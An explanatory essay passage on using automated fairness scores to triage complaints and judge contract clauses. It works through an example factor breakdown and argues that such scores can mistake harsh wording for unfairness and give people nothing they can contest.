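A complaints office that sorted letters by fairness score could similarly mistake harsh wording for serious unfairness. A tenant who wrote politely, or in a second language, might wait longer than an angry tenant who had lost a deposit of the same size. The office could check for this by comparing the scores of complaints that investigators had judged equally serious across groups of tenants. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people should not use a measure where its consequences would compromise values they want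 to uphold.

### What the named factors explain

Izzidien and colleagues value the named factors for their transparency. Suppose a clause scores −0.30 on responsibility, −0.20 on personal benefit, −0.10 on public benefit, −0.05 on consequence and 0.05 on emotion. With equal weights, its average is −0.12, and responsibility accounts for half of the −0.60 total. This breakdown explains the arithmetic exactly and could help a developer notice that an odd result comes mostly from one factor.

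The breakdown doesn't show which words in the clause produced the −0.30, or whether the responsibility factor measures responsibility. It also may not separate the factors well, since their scores seem to have been nearly interchangeable when computed with SBERT.

A customer who wants to challenge the clause needs a reason such as "the company can raise the price, but I can't cancel", which a lawyer can check against the contract and the company can answer. A responsibility score of −0.30 gives neither side anything to argue about. Jacobs and Wallach note that teachers often had no way to contest decisions based on their scores. If an office uses a fairness score to decide which cases to read first, someone should still read each case and justify the decision without relying on the score.
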